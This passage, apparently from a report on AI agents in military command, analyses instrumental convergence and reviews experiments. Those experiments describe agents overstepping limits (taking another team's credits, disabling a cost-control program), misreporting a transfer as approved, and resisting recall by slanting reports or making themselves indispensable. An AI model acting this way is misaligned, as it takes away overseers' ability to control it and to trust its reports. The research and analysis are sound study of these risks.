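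METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the set contains few that are long enough. A handful of tasks can therefore move a high estimate by many hours. METR also described its June figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. The measurements show that the best agents have an even chance of completing well-defined software tasks that would take a person roughly two working days, and perhaps considerably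 longer ones.

### What 16 hours implies for a month of work

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate success on longer tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of work. Its success rate then falls by half with each additional horizon's worth of work, much as a radioactive material decays:

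success = 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the task's length in human working hours and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. If *h* is 16 hours, the agent completes an 8-hour task 71% of the time and a 32-hour task 25% of the time. A 160-hour task, which is four ordinary weeks of work for one person, is ten horizons long, so the success rate is 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

The answer depends heavily on the horizon. The table applies Ord's formula to the same 160-hour task. Its last column shows when agents would reach each horizon if the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months.

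| 50% horizon | Chance of completing 160 hours of work | Date, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% | March 2026 |
| 32 hours | 3% | July 2026 |
| 64 hours | 18% | November 2026 |
| 160 hours | 50% | April 2027 |
| About 1,050 hours | 90% | March 2028 |

METR's 16 hours is a minimum, so the chance for the model it tested may have been well above one in a thousand. Ord fitted his formula to METR's earlier results and left open whether it holds for other kinds of work.

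The formula may be too pessimistic for a campaign because it treats every failure as final. Commanders often make mistakes and recover from most of them. If the strait agent sends a convoy out six hours late, it can change the next day's schedule and continue the campaign. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors could keep going far longer than its horizon suggests.

Human checks could help even more. Suppose an officer reviews each eight hours' worth of the agent's work and sends back anything that has failed. The 160 hours are then split into twenty pieces, each with a 71% chance of success, and the agent always finishes, after about 28 attempts. But this assumes that the officer catches every failure. If the officer misses one failure in ten, the chance that all twenty pieces are sound drops to about 44%. Some pieces also can't be redone, because the agent has already fired the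 missiles or moved the ships.

There is also reason to expect worse results than the formula predicts, because METR's tasks have no enemy who studies the agent's habits and changes tactics. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a more adaptive opponent in a small simulation. A planning program won 92% of its battles when the opponent had a single reply to each plan, but 82% when the opponent could draw eight replies and choose the best. The programs were simple and picked actions partly at random, so we can't infer much about language models from the exact figures, but an enemy in the strait would have weeks to look for a better reply.

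An agent's reliability may also fall as the weeks pass. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in earlier War College experiments, language models had no dependable memory beyond the text they could take in at one time. Newer agents keep notes, but a wrong entry from week one can cause errors in every plan that draws on it. The chance of a fatal error would then be higher on day 30 than on day 3, whereas it is constant in Ord's formula.

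### Where the trend points

According to METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026) and Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*, 2026) put the doubling time close to four months. Anthropic expects that if this trend continues, AI systems could at some point in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

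Even on the faster view, an agent that reaches a 160-hour horizon in spring 2027 would fail at tasks of that length half the time. Few commanders would accept those odds, and by the same arithmetic, 90% reliability would come a year later. A campaign also takes far more than a month of one person's work. A staff of 50 working ten hours a day for 40 days would put in 20,000 hours. Ord's formula can't simply use 20,000 as its *t*, because much of that work runs in parallel and many errors in it would do no lasting damage. Still, the gap between a long software task and a campaign is much larger than the table suggests.

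AI systems' military judgment may also improve more slowly than their software skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 53% of the MA-Bench items right, compared with 44% for the company's earlier GPT-5.4. The gain is real but modest, and two models can't establish a trend. Agents may soon be able to work for weeks on well-defined problems, but nobody has shown that they can do so against an enemy.

### How a failing agent can do harm

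A weak agent would still be unsafe to put in charge. When an agent fails one of METR's tasks, the result is a program that doesn't work, and the testers record a failure. But an agent that loses track of a campaign may keep issuing orders, and the ships will keep following them. Its messages may not reveal the problem, because a plan with a crucial omission can read as smoothly as a good one.

A single order can do great damage, and planning one action takes far less than 16 hours of work. The current mix of strengths and weaknesses adds to the danger. The best tool in the Air Force's experiment was very good at short, bounded problems with clean data, while the models in MA-Bench did worst at anticipating the decisions that a situation would lead to. An agent with both traits could plan an effective strike on an enemy headquarters and overlook that officers from the larger power work in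 the building. This could happen even if the agent had none of the readiness to escalate that researchers have seen in simulated crises. By day 25, the agent might fail at its actual objective because it has too few escorts left to protect the merchant ships, but the coalition could already be at war with a nuclear power.

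## Why would a campaign objective lead an agent to preempt, gather resources and disable enemy command?

An agent that plans well can also do harm, because a military objective can often be reached effectively in ways the commander never asked for. The commander in the strait asked for safe passage for 40 merchant ships a day and said nothing about striking the enemy first, building up reserves or disabling the enemy's headquarters. Each of these could make safe passage for 40 ships a day more likely, so an agent might adopt it as an instrumental subgoal, a goal pursued because it helps achieve another.

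Some AI researchers argue that a few such subgoals are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to pursue them. Several philosophers think this argument proves much less than its supporters claim. Their objections are good, but they weaken the case for some military subgoals far more than for others.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged unless their designers took precautions. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro expected the robot to resist shutdown and break into other machines, even though nobody would program it to, because doing so would help it pursue its goal.

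In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He claimed that certain things raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals it pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates were survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

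The thesis doesn't require the agent to feel fear or ambition. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with their other plans.

The length of a task strongly affects whether an agent has a reason to preserve itself. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future, because an agent can do more to achieve such a goal if it still exists later. A program that works out one search route for the mine-clearing ships finishes in minutes, and nothing that happens to it afterwards affects the route. But an agent responsible for traffic until day 40 has a reason to stay in charge until then.

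### Tarsney's formal version

Bostrom stated his thesis informally, which left its meaning open to dispute. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney formalized it using decision theory. He models the agent's situation as a tree. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. Each strategy the agent might follow gives every outcome a certain probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

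Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by assigning values to the outcomes at random. He favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of values except indifference to everything. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which means that it picks the option whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Power is then a convergent goal if an agent with random values tends to choose the more powerful of two positions.

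How strongly the random agent favors a position with a wider range of lotteries depends on how the range is wider. If one position offers every lottery that the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk or loss to get there. All-purpose resources such as money or energy come close to this second case. Survival fits too, because an agent that survives can always do nothing, which leaves it able to bring about most of what would have followed from its destruction.

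Real choices are seldom so clear, because most actions open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. His proof compares two positions, and the same comparison can be made in a campaign with three possible endings: the strait is open, the strait is closed, or the war widens. Position A lets the agent rule out any one ending, leaving even odds between the other two. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one ending to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

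An agent that scores a wider war as 0 and either of the other endings as 1 expects a score of 1 from position A and 0.8 from position B, so it prefers A. But an agent that scores an open strait as 1 and everything else as 0 expects 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, so it chooses B and accepts a 20% chance of a wider war. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the goal, so a commander's wording of the objective influences what kind of power an agent will seek.

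The difficulty disappears for absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so it gives up nothing by taking that power. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and he concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The thesis may predict little when an agent has many strong rivals and seeking power is risky.

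A military campaign lies between these cases. The coalition might come close to controlling everything that moves through one narrow waterway, but it has no such control over the larger power, the ally's politics or the insurers. Tarsney's theorems therefore give only modest support to the idea that the strait agent would seek power in general.

### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI agent's choice likewise depends on the drawbacks, the chance of failure and the alternatives, and if we don't know its goals, we don't know what it would count as a drawback.

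Gallow also draws the agent's desires at random, but he lets it care about its own actions as well as their results. The agent may therefore prefer not to hoard resources, just as it may value what they would let it do. He finds only three biases: toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that lead to more choices later.

None of these biases is the same as seeking resources or survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The random agent tends to play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow adds that a bias can make an action more likely than its alternatives without making it likely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion may favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick exactly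 500 million.

David Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several goals might not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that defenders of this claim need to show how far an agent would go to get power, not just that power is useful.

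Thorstad thinks language models give some reason for optimism. Older examples of misdirected AI mostly involve simple programs that followed a badly chosen reward literally. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that, under certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Shutdown closes every option, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that counting the possible goals doesn't show which goal a trained agent will have. He could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the street and help her in only a few ways, but that doesn't make him any more likely to rob her. He adds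 that engineers could reverse the count by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep.

These objections largely defeat the claim that an agent with unknown goals will seek power by default. Random goals are a poor model of any system that developers have trained for a purpose. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow said the place to object was how he assigned probabilities to the agent's possible desires.

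### Why war is a different case

A military agent's commander gives it an objective that anyone can read. Bostrom treated an agent's design as a separate way of predicting its behaviour, because an agent whose designers have succeeded in giving it a stable goal will pursue that goal. The uncertainty lies in everything the objective leaves out, such as how much a day's traffic is worth compared with the risk of a wider war.

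*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the main accounts may be inadequate. This is a serious gap for an arbitrary goal, but a stated objective also helps here. If the objective is to get 40 ships through each day, promoting it can simply mean raising the probability that 40 ships get through.

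In war, an agent also faces an opponent. When two sides want different things and neither will give way, one can be sure of its outcome only if the other lacks the power to prevent it. An enemy trying to close a strait that the coalition wants open is a clear example. Tarsney notes that power in his sense is not always a contest, since friends ordering a pizza could each get any topping they asked for if the others would always give way. He leaves the formal treatment of conflicts between agents to later work.

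Thorstad's point about scruples is also weaker here. A well-trained model may refuse to rob a bank because everything it has learned condemns bank robbery. But military writing is full of approving accounts of surprise attacks, massed reserves and raids on headquarters, so an agent could adopt any of these while behaving like the good commanders described in its sources. A single badly judged strike would be dangerous even if the agent had no wish to rule the world.

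The only part of the two philosophers' objections that still stands is that a subgoal's usefulness has to be weighed against its drawbacks. This can be done for each military subgoal using the campaign's own numbers.

### Striking first

Preemption means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Suppose that on day 12 the agent receives an intelligence report that the enemy may be about to fire on the coalition's ships. The agent can strike the launch sites now or wait.

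Three values, on a scale from 0 to 1, describe the results. *P* is the value of the campaign if the agent waits and no attack comes. *F* is its value if the agent strikes first, and *S* is its value if the enemy does. If *p* is the chance that the enemy will attack, waiting is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*P* on average. Striking is worth *F*. The agent does better by striking when

*p* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*)

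The numerator is the value lost by striking when no attack was coming, and the denominator is the difference in value between peace and being struck first. If *P* = 1, *F* = 0.7 and *S* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, so the agent would hold its fire unless an attack was more likely than that.

Suppose the objective leaves out part of the value of avoiding war. Peace saves lives, keeps the alliance together and leaves room for diplomacy, but a count of merchant ships measures none of this. The omission lowers *P* but doesn't change *F* or *S*, because in both of those cases the fighting has already begun, so the threshold falls quickly.

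| Value the agent gives to no attack (*P*) | Chance of enemy attack above which it strikes |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 0% |

If the intelligence report gives a 20% chance of attack, waiting is worth 0.84 under the commander's full values and striking is worth 0.7, so the commander would wait. The agent with *P* = 0.75 values waiting at 0.64, so it strikes. Its arithmetic and its reading of the intelligence are correct, and it reaches a different decision only because it values peace less than the commander does.

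The commander's intent mentions avoiding a wider war but does not say how much weight to give that aim, so the agent has to choose the weight itself. The agent might also decide that a limited exchange of fire with the enemy does not count as a wider war. A human officer could receive the same incomplete instruction, and many governments claim a right to act in self-defence against an imminent attack. But the officer would usually need approval from people who answer for the political consequences, and they would take the risk of a wider war into account.

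A long campaign makes a low threshold more dangerous. Intelligence is noisy, so the estimate of *p* will sometimes jump when the real risk hasn't changed. Suppose there is a 3% chance each day of a false alarm that pushes the estimate above the 9% threshold. An agent with a one-day task would have a 3% chance of striking by mistake. Over 40 days, if the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%.

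A good agent would also look for choices that the formula leaves out. It could pull its ships out of range, warn the enemy through diplomats, or wait a few hours for better information. If moving the ships raises *S* from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for the agent with *P* = 0.75 rises from 9% to 20%. But pulling the ships back also interrupts the convoys, and an agent that counts only ships will be reluctant to do it.

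The enemy can make the same calculation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the result the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar might prefer to leave, and the householder might prefer to let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

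Suppose the enemy in the strait also has a threshold of 37.5% for striking first, and initially puts the chance of a coalition attack at 10%. It then learns that the coalition's forces are commanded by an agent that will strike on weak evidence. If this raises its estimate to 40%, striking first becomes the enemy's better option, although the coalition's aims have not changed. The coalition's agent will see the enemy's preparations and raise its own estimate of the chance of an enemy attack.

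### Building up forces and supplies

Gallow uses the example of an errand to show that gathering resources is often a bad idea. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the milk. A simple calculation shows when gathering them becomes worthwhile.

Suppose a build-up takes *c* days, during which the agent makes no other progress, and afterwards raises its daily rate of progress by a fraction *g*. Over a horizon of *T* days, the agent that builds up achieves (*T* − *c*)(1 + *g*) days' worth of progress, compared with *T* for an agent that starts at once. The build-up pays only if

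*T* > *c*(1 + *g*) / *g*

In the strait, three days spent setting up a repair base and a fuel depot might let the coalition escort 25% more ships per day. With *c* = 3 and *g* = 0.25, the horizon has to exceed 15 days for the build-up to increase the total number of ships escorted. In a 30-day campaign, the agent makes 27 × 1.25 = 33.75 days' worth of progress, almost four days more than it would without the build-up. In a one-day task, the build-up can't help because the task ends before the base is ready.

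Whether the agent has reason to build up first therefore depends on how much of the campaign it controls. The build-up is worth the delay if its orders cover all 40 days, but not if they cover only the ten days before traffic must start. A commander who has watched the agent handle many short jobs without asking for anything extra has therefore learned little about how it will handle a long one.

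The incentive to build up first can also compound. If every further build-up took three days and again raised the current rate of progress by 25%, an agent maximising total progress over 30 days would keep building until 15 days were left. In practice, each addition helps less than the one before, since a second fuel depot adds little to the first, and the strait's traffic can't stop for two weeks.

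The case for gathering resources also depends on whether the objective has a ceiling. An order to move as many ships as possible has none, but a target of 40 ships a day does, so the forty-first ship adds nothing to the score. The ceiling weakens the case for gathering more but doesn't remove it. An agent that can never be certain of reaching 40 tomorrow can always make it a little more likely with another escort, another tanker or a larger stock of missiles.

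Building up reserves is good practice, and most commanders would welcome an agent doing it. The commander's orders limit forces to contain this buildup, but the limit covers only ships, aircraft and troops. An agent trying to raise its chances of success therefore has a reason to acquire more of what the orders don't limit, such as port space, spare parts and satellite time.

### Disabling enemy command

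Command and control is the people, communications and procedures that direct a force. Military thinkers have long treated it as a valuable target because, in theory, a force without direction can't combine its parts, even if most of its weapons still work. John Warden, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas influenced the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, pictured an enemy state as five rings with its leadership at the centre. That campaign attacked Iraqi headquarters and communications from the first night.

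The strait agent could reach the same conclusion without having read Warden. The enemy has mines, missiles and small boats. Destroying a missile battery weakens one of these, while disabling the headquarters that coordinates them weakens all three. Losing the headquarters also slows the enemy in finding new tactics, such as the harassment of shipping in week three. A longer campaign gives the enemy more chances to adapt in this way, which makes an attack on its command more useful.

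Tarsney's remark about rivalry gives the general form of the argument. The coalition can be sure the strait will stay open only if the enemy lacks the power to close it, and that power depends on the enemy's command. This reasoning does not assume random goals, and it would apply to almost any objective that a determined opponent was trying to block.

An attack on enemy command can also lower the threshold for striking first. If it makes a first strike more effective and raises *F* from 0.7 to 0.74, the threshold for the agent with *P* = 0.75 falls from 9% to about 2%. The enemy may expect such an attack, too. If losing its headquarters would lower the enemy's own *S* from 0.2 to 0, its threshold falls from 37.5% to 30%, which gives it more reason to strike first.

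The objective doesn't account for most of the drawbacks of attacking enemy headquarters. The headquarters may house officers from the larger power, and someone on the enemy side has to be able to order a ceasefire. The commander forbade attacks on the capital and on civilian ports but never mentioned headquarters elsewhere. An agent could reasonably read this omission as permission, since the orders list what is off limits, or as a sign that the commander had not considered the matter and would want to be asked. Doctrine generally favours such attacks, but that doesn't settle which reading this commander had in mind.

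### Subgoals aimed at the agent's own side

Striking first, gathering resources and disabling enemy command are unsanctioned subgoals if the commander did not authorise them, but human commanders pursue them too, and a superior could approve any of them. Subgoals that work against the agent's own side are harder to explain as the behaviour of a zealous but normal commander.

| Subgoal | Do human commanders adopt it? | When is it unsanctioned? |
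|---|---|---|
| Striking first | Yes, usually with political approval | If nobody with the authority approved the strike |
| Building up reserves | Yes, routinely | If it breaks a limit in the orders |
| Disabling enemy command | Yes, doctrine favours it | If the agent treats silence as consent |
| Taking assets from other commands | Sometimes, and their superiors try to stop it | If the agent bypasses the headquarters that allocates them |
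| Avoiding a recall | Rarely, and at the risk of a court martial | Always |

An agent might take assets from other commands because more resources would help it meet its objective. Suppose a neighbouring command is using two tanker aircraft that would help the strait agent keep its patrols in the air. The agent's objective gives no value to the neighbour's mission, so it doesn't count the neighbour's loss of the tankers as a drawback. A human commander would ask a higher headquarters, which would weigh the needs of both. An agent with access to the scheduling system might book the tankers itself, or overstate its need so that its request is approved. Davidovic notes that agents built on language models can assign sensors and other systems to a job without going back to the operator, and this freedom is part of their appeal.

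A recall threatens the objective more directly. The campaign should bring 1,200 merchant ships through the strait in its last 30 days. If the commander calls it off after day 25, the final 600 will not sail. An agent that sees a 20% chance of this expects, on average, 120 fewer ships to get through. If it counts only ships, it has a reason to remove the chance of a recall whenever doing so would reduce the total by fewer than 120.

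Clark, a researcher at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, makes this argument in general terms. He claims that the human power to override an agent hinders any goal the agent treats as settled, meaning that the agent sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake in the goal or in its own work. The agent could respond by removing its overseers, obeying them, making itself indispensable or influencing their decisions, depending on the drawbacks of each option. A goal that includes protecting people rules out harming the overseers, but it still allows the agent to influence their decisions or make itself indispensable to them.

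In the strait, the agent could manage the commander without disobeying an order. It might emphasise the ships that got through in its daily reports and mention the shrinking stock of missiles only briefly. Or it might favour plans that only it understands well enough to run, so that recalling it seems riskier than letting it continue.

Human commanders have also disregarded orders. At the Battle of Copenhagen in 1801, Horatio Nelson is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. His superiors forgave him because he won. But Nelson shared their aims, faced the same danger as his fleet, and knew that a defeat would probably have ended his career. An agent lacks these restraints unless its developers have trained something equivalent into it.

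Thorstad's objection is strongest here. Military writers praise surprise and concentration of force, but they condemn insubordination and false reports, and a model that has absorbed those norms has the scruples he describes. Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents must protect their goals at all. Gallow finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires, while Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep them. If they are right, an agent whose commander rewrites the objective on day 20 could accept the change without being irrational.

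Clark accepts that his argument establishes an incentive but does not predict how strongly an agent will act on it. He also says the incentive reverses when an agent is unsure whether it has understood its objective, because it can then treat a recall as information. The commander may be calling off the operation because diplomats have agreed a truce, which would achieve the campaign's purpose better than another 600 ships. Such an agent has a reason to obey, provided it expects its commander's judgment to be sound. It might look no different from an agent with a settled goal until someone tries to recall it.

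## Do AI agents take such steps unasked when they are tested?

The theory of subgoals explains why an agent might take resources, resist a recall or strike first, but it does not estimate how often today's models do such things unasked. Researchers have looked for evidence in two kinds of test. In one, agents do ordinary computing jobs in which a shortcut would help. In the other, language models lead countries in simulated wars.

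### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on seven small jobs that they can attempt by an approved route or by a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one job, the agent has to keep a team's cloud services running when the team has nearly run out of credits. It may scale the services down or ask for an extension. It also has a tool that can move credits out of another team's account, which normally requires approval from the finance department. In another job, a cost-control program is about to end a half-finished training run for a machine-learning model. The agent may save the run's progress and ask for more time, but it can also disable the program.

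Taking another team's credits is like the strait agent booking a neighbouring command's tanker aircraft, and disabling the cost-control program is like avoiding a recall. Other shortcuts include using someone else's account and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. None of the jobs involves an enemy, so the study includes nothing like a first strike or an attack on a headquarters.

Ten models did every job three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. A program checked the accounts and files to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the agent's motives. Agents used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 57 of those runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it. The researchers later had other language models review the records of the 86 runs. The review supported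 83 of them and raised doubts about three.

The 5.1% is an average over very different conditions. Each row of the table covers 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts in the first and last rows, and the other counts are calculated from the percentages and total they report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
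| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the job is critical | 4 |
| The same, but the job is critical and survival is at stake | 3 |
| Rule on the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

Raising the stakes made no visible difference, but agents used the shortcut much more often when it was useful. When the rules allowed it, they used it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't. This is fairly good evidence that they used it for what it achieved and not from habit or confusion. These two conditions, in which the shortcut was allowed, account for 18 of the 86 shortcuts. Without them, the rate is 68 in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%.

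Agents took 14 shortcuts under a vague rule, compared with 4 under a clear one. The strait commander's orders have a similar gap, because they never mention enemy headquarters outside the capital.

### When the approved route is blocked

The biggest change came when the researchers blocked the approved route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish the job. Agents then took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. The right response in this position is to stop and report the problem. GPT-5.5 did so in one run of the cloud-credits job, leaving the job unfinished when it was 500 credits short and had tried everything the rules allowed. In the same situation, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

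In 74 of the 83 supported cases, the agents tried the approved route before taking the shortcut. In 69, they had opened a document that set out the rules before they acted.

Blocked routes in an office are usually accidents that the people nearby want to clear, but in war the enemy blocks routes on purpose and looks for the next one to block as soon as the agent finds a way round. The strait agent is approved to get 40 ships through each day by clearing a channel and escorting the traffic, and the enemy will spend the whole campaign trying to make that impossible. When the ally closes its air base on day 17, the agent may have no authorised way left to meet the target. A long campaign would therefore repeatedly block the agent's approved route, which is the condition that produced the most shortcuts.

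This repetition also makes a clean record less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were each tested in the blocked condition 21 times and never used the shortcut. Even if those runs were fully independent, 0 in 21 would rule out only rates above about 13%, with 95% confidence. An agent with a 13% rate that met ten blocked routes in a campaign would have about a 75% chance of taking at least one forbidden step (1 − 0.87^10). Each model's true rate may well be close to zero, but 21 runs are too few to show it.

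Simple measures made the agents use the shortcut less often. The researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models and the three jobs that had caused the most trouble, and the agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then separately tested a general reminder to report obstacles, a specific statement of the limits in the agent's instructions, and an approved way to record that the job could not be finished. Each reduced the number to 4 of 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved much more than Gemini 3 Flash. In one run, Pro filed the approved report only after it had overridden the maintenance controls and finished the job.

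The strait commander could also try telling the agent that "we can't move 40 ships today" is an acceptable report. Eighteen runs per remedy are too few to predict how well this would work, especially for an agent that has spent three weeks trying to meet its target and has a way to do it.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim that such statements were deliberate lies, and they found no coherent planning against the user. A commander who relied on the agent's daily reports would be misled whether or not the false statements were deliberate.

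The jobs were short and simple compared with a campaign. They involved no live users or other agents, nothing carried over from week to week, and mistakes had no permanent effect. The study shows that a blocked route made shortcuts more likely in these seven jobs, but the rate of shortcuts could be much higher or lower in a headquarters.

### Does training for a goal make it worse?

If these subgoals help with almost any objective, training a model to achieve objectives might strengthen them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3, a small open language model whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios, on subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each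 answer expressed the behaviour being tested.

The earliest copy did so in 25.0% of its answers. A round of training on preferred answers raised this to 38.2%. The developers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. The rate climbed to 46.1% early in this stage and then fell steadily to 11.8% in the finished model. A larger version of OLMo-3 also ended with a lower rate than it started with.

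This is weak evidence against the view that more training towards a goal always means more of these subgoals. A second judging model agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on 55% when the rate was at its highest. The study's abstract and main text give different significance levels for the same comparison, although all pass the usual threshold. The scenarios also test what a model writes, unlike *Instrumental Choices*, which tests an agent's actions.

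A model solving maths problems also has little to gain from seizing resources or disabling an opponent. A model rewarded for winning wargames could develop quite differently. Alparslan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model family and these scenarios.

The most useful of these findings for armed forces may be how much the rate changed between versions of one model. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, but if behaviour can change this much during training, a good test result for one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

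### Lessons from research on apes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, strongly criticised earlier experiments on misbehaving AI. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares those experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement when she first saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. The field soon lost its funding.

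Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers risk the same mistakes. They object that many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe models in terms of human motives without good reason. In some experiments, for instance, researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If the model is inconsistent about which instruction it follows, they report that it resists shutdown. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might be inconsistent in the same way, and nobody would consider it dangerous.

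Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and removed its other ways of reaching the goal. They think we can learn little from such contrived set-ups about how often a model would do this in the real world. They call for more rigorous methods because they think the danger should be taken seriously.

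*Instrumental Choices* addresses many of these complaints. It reports every run, compares matched conditions and uses mundane jobs with no menacing story. In its blocked condition, much as in the blackmail scenario, the agent has no permitted way to finish the job, though it can still stop and report. That is a fair criticism of a study about office work, where such obstacles are uncommon, but a much weaker one when the results are applied to war, where an enemy creates them.

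### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested several generations of models in simulated wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run fictional countries and found that several tended to escalate. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their choices. Those models are now obsolete, but the comparison with people is still valuable because many such studies lack one.

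The best-known recent experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War United States and Soviet Union. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait and react. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

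By Payne's count, the players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a token one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of actions taken.

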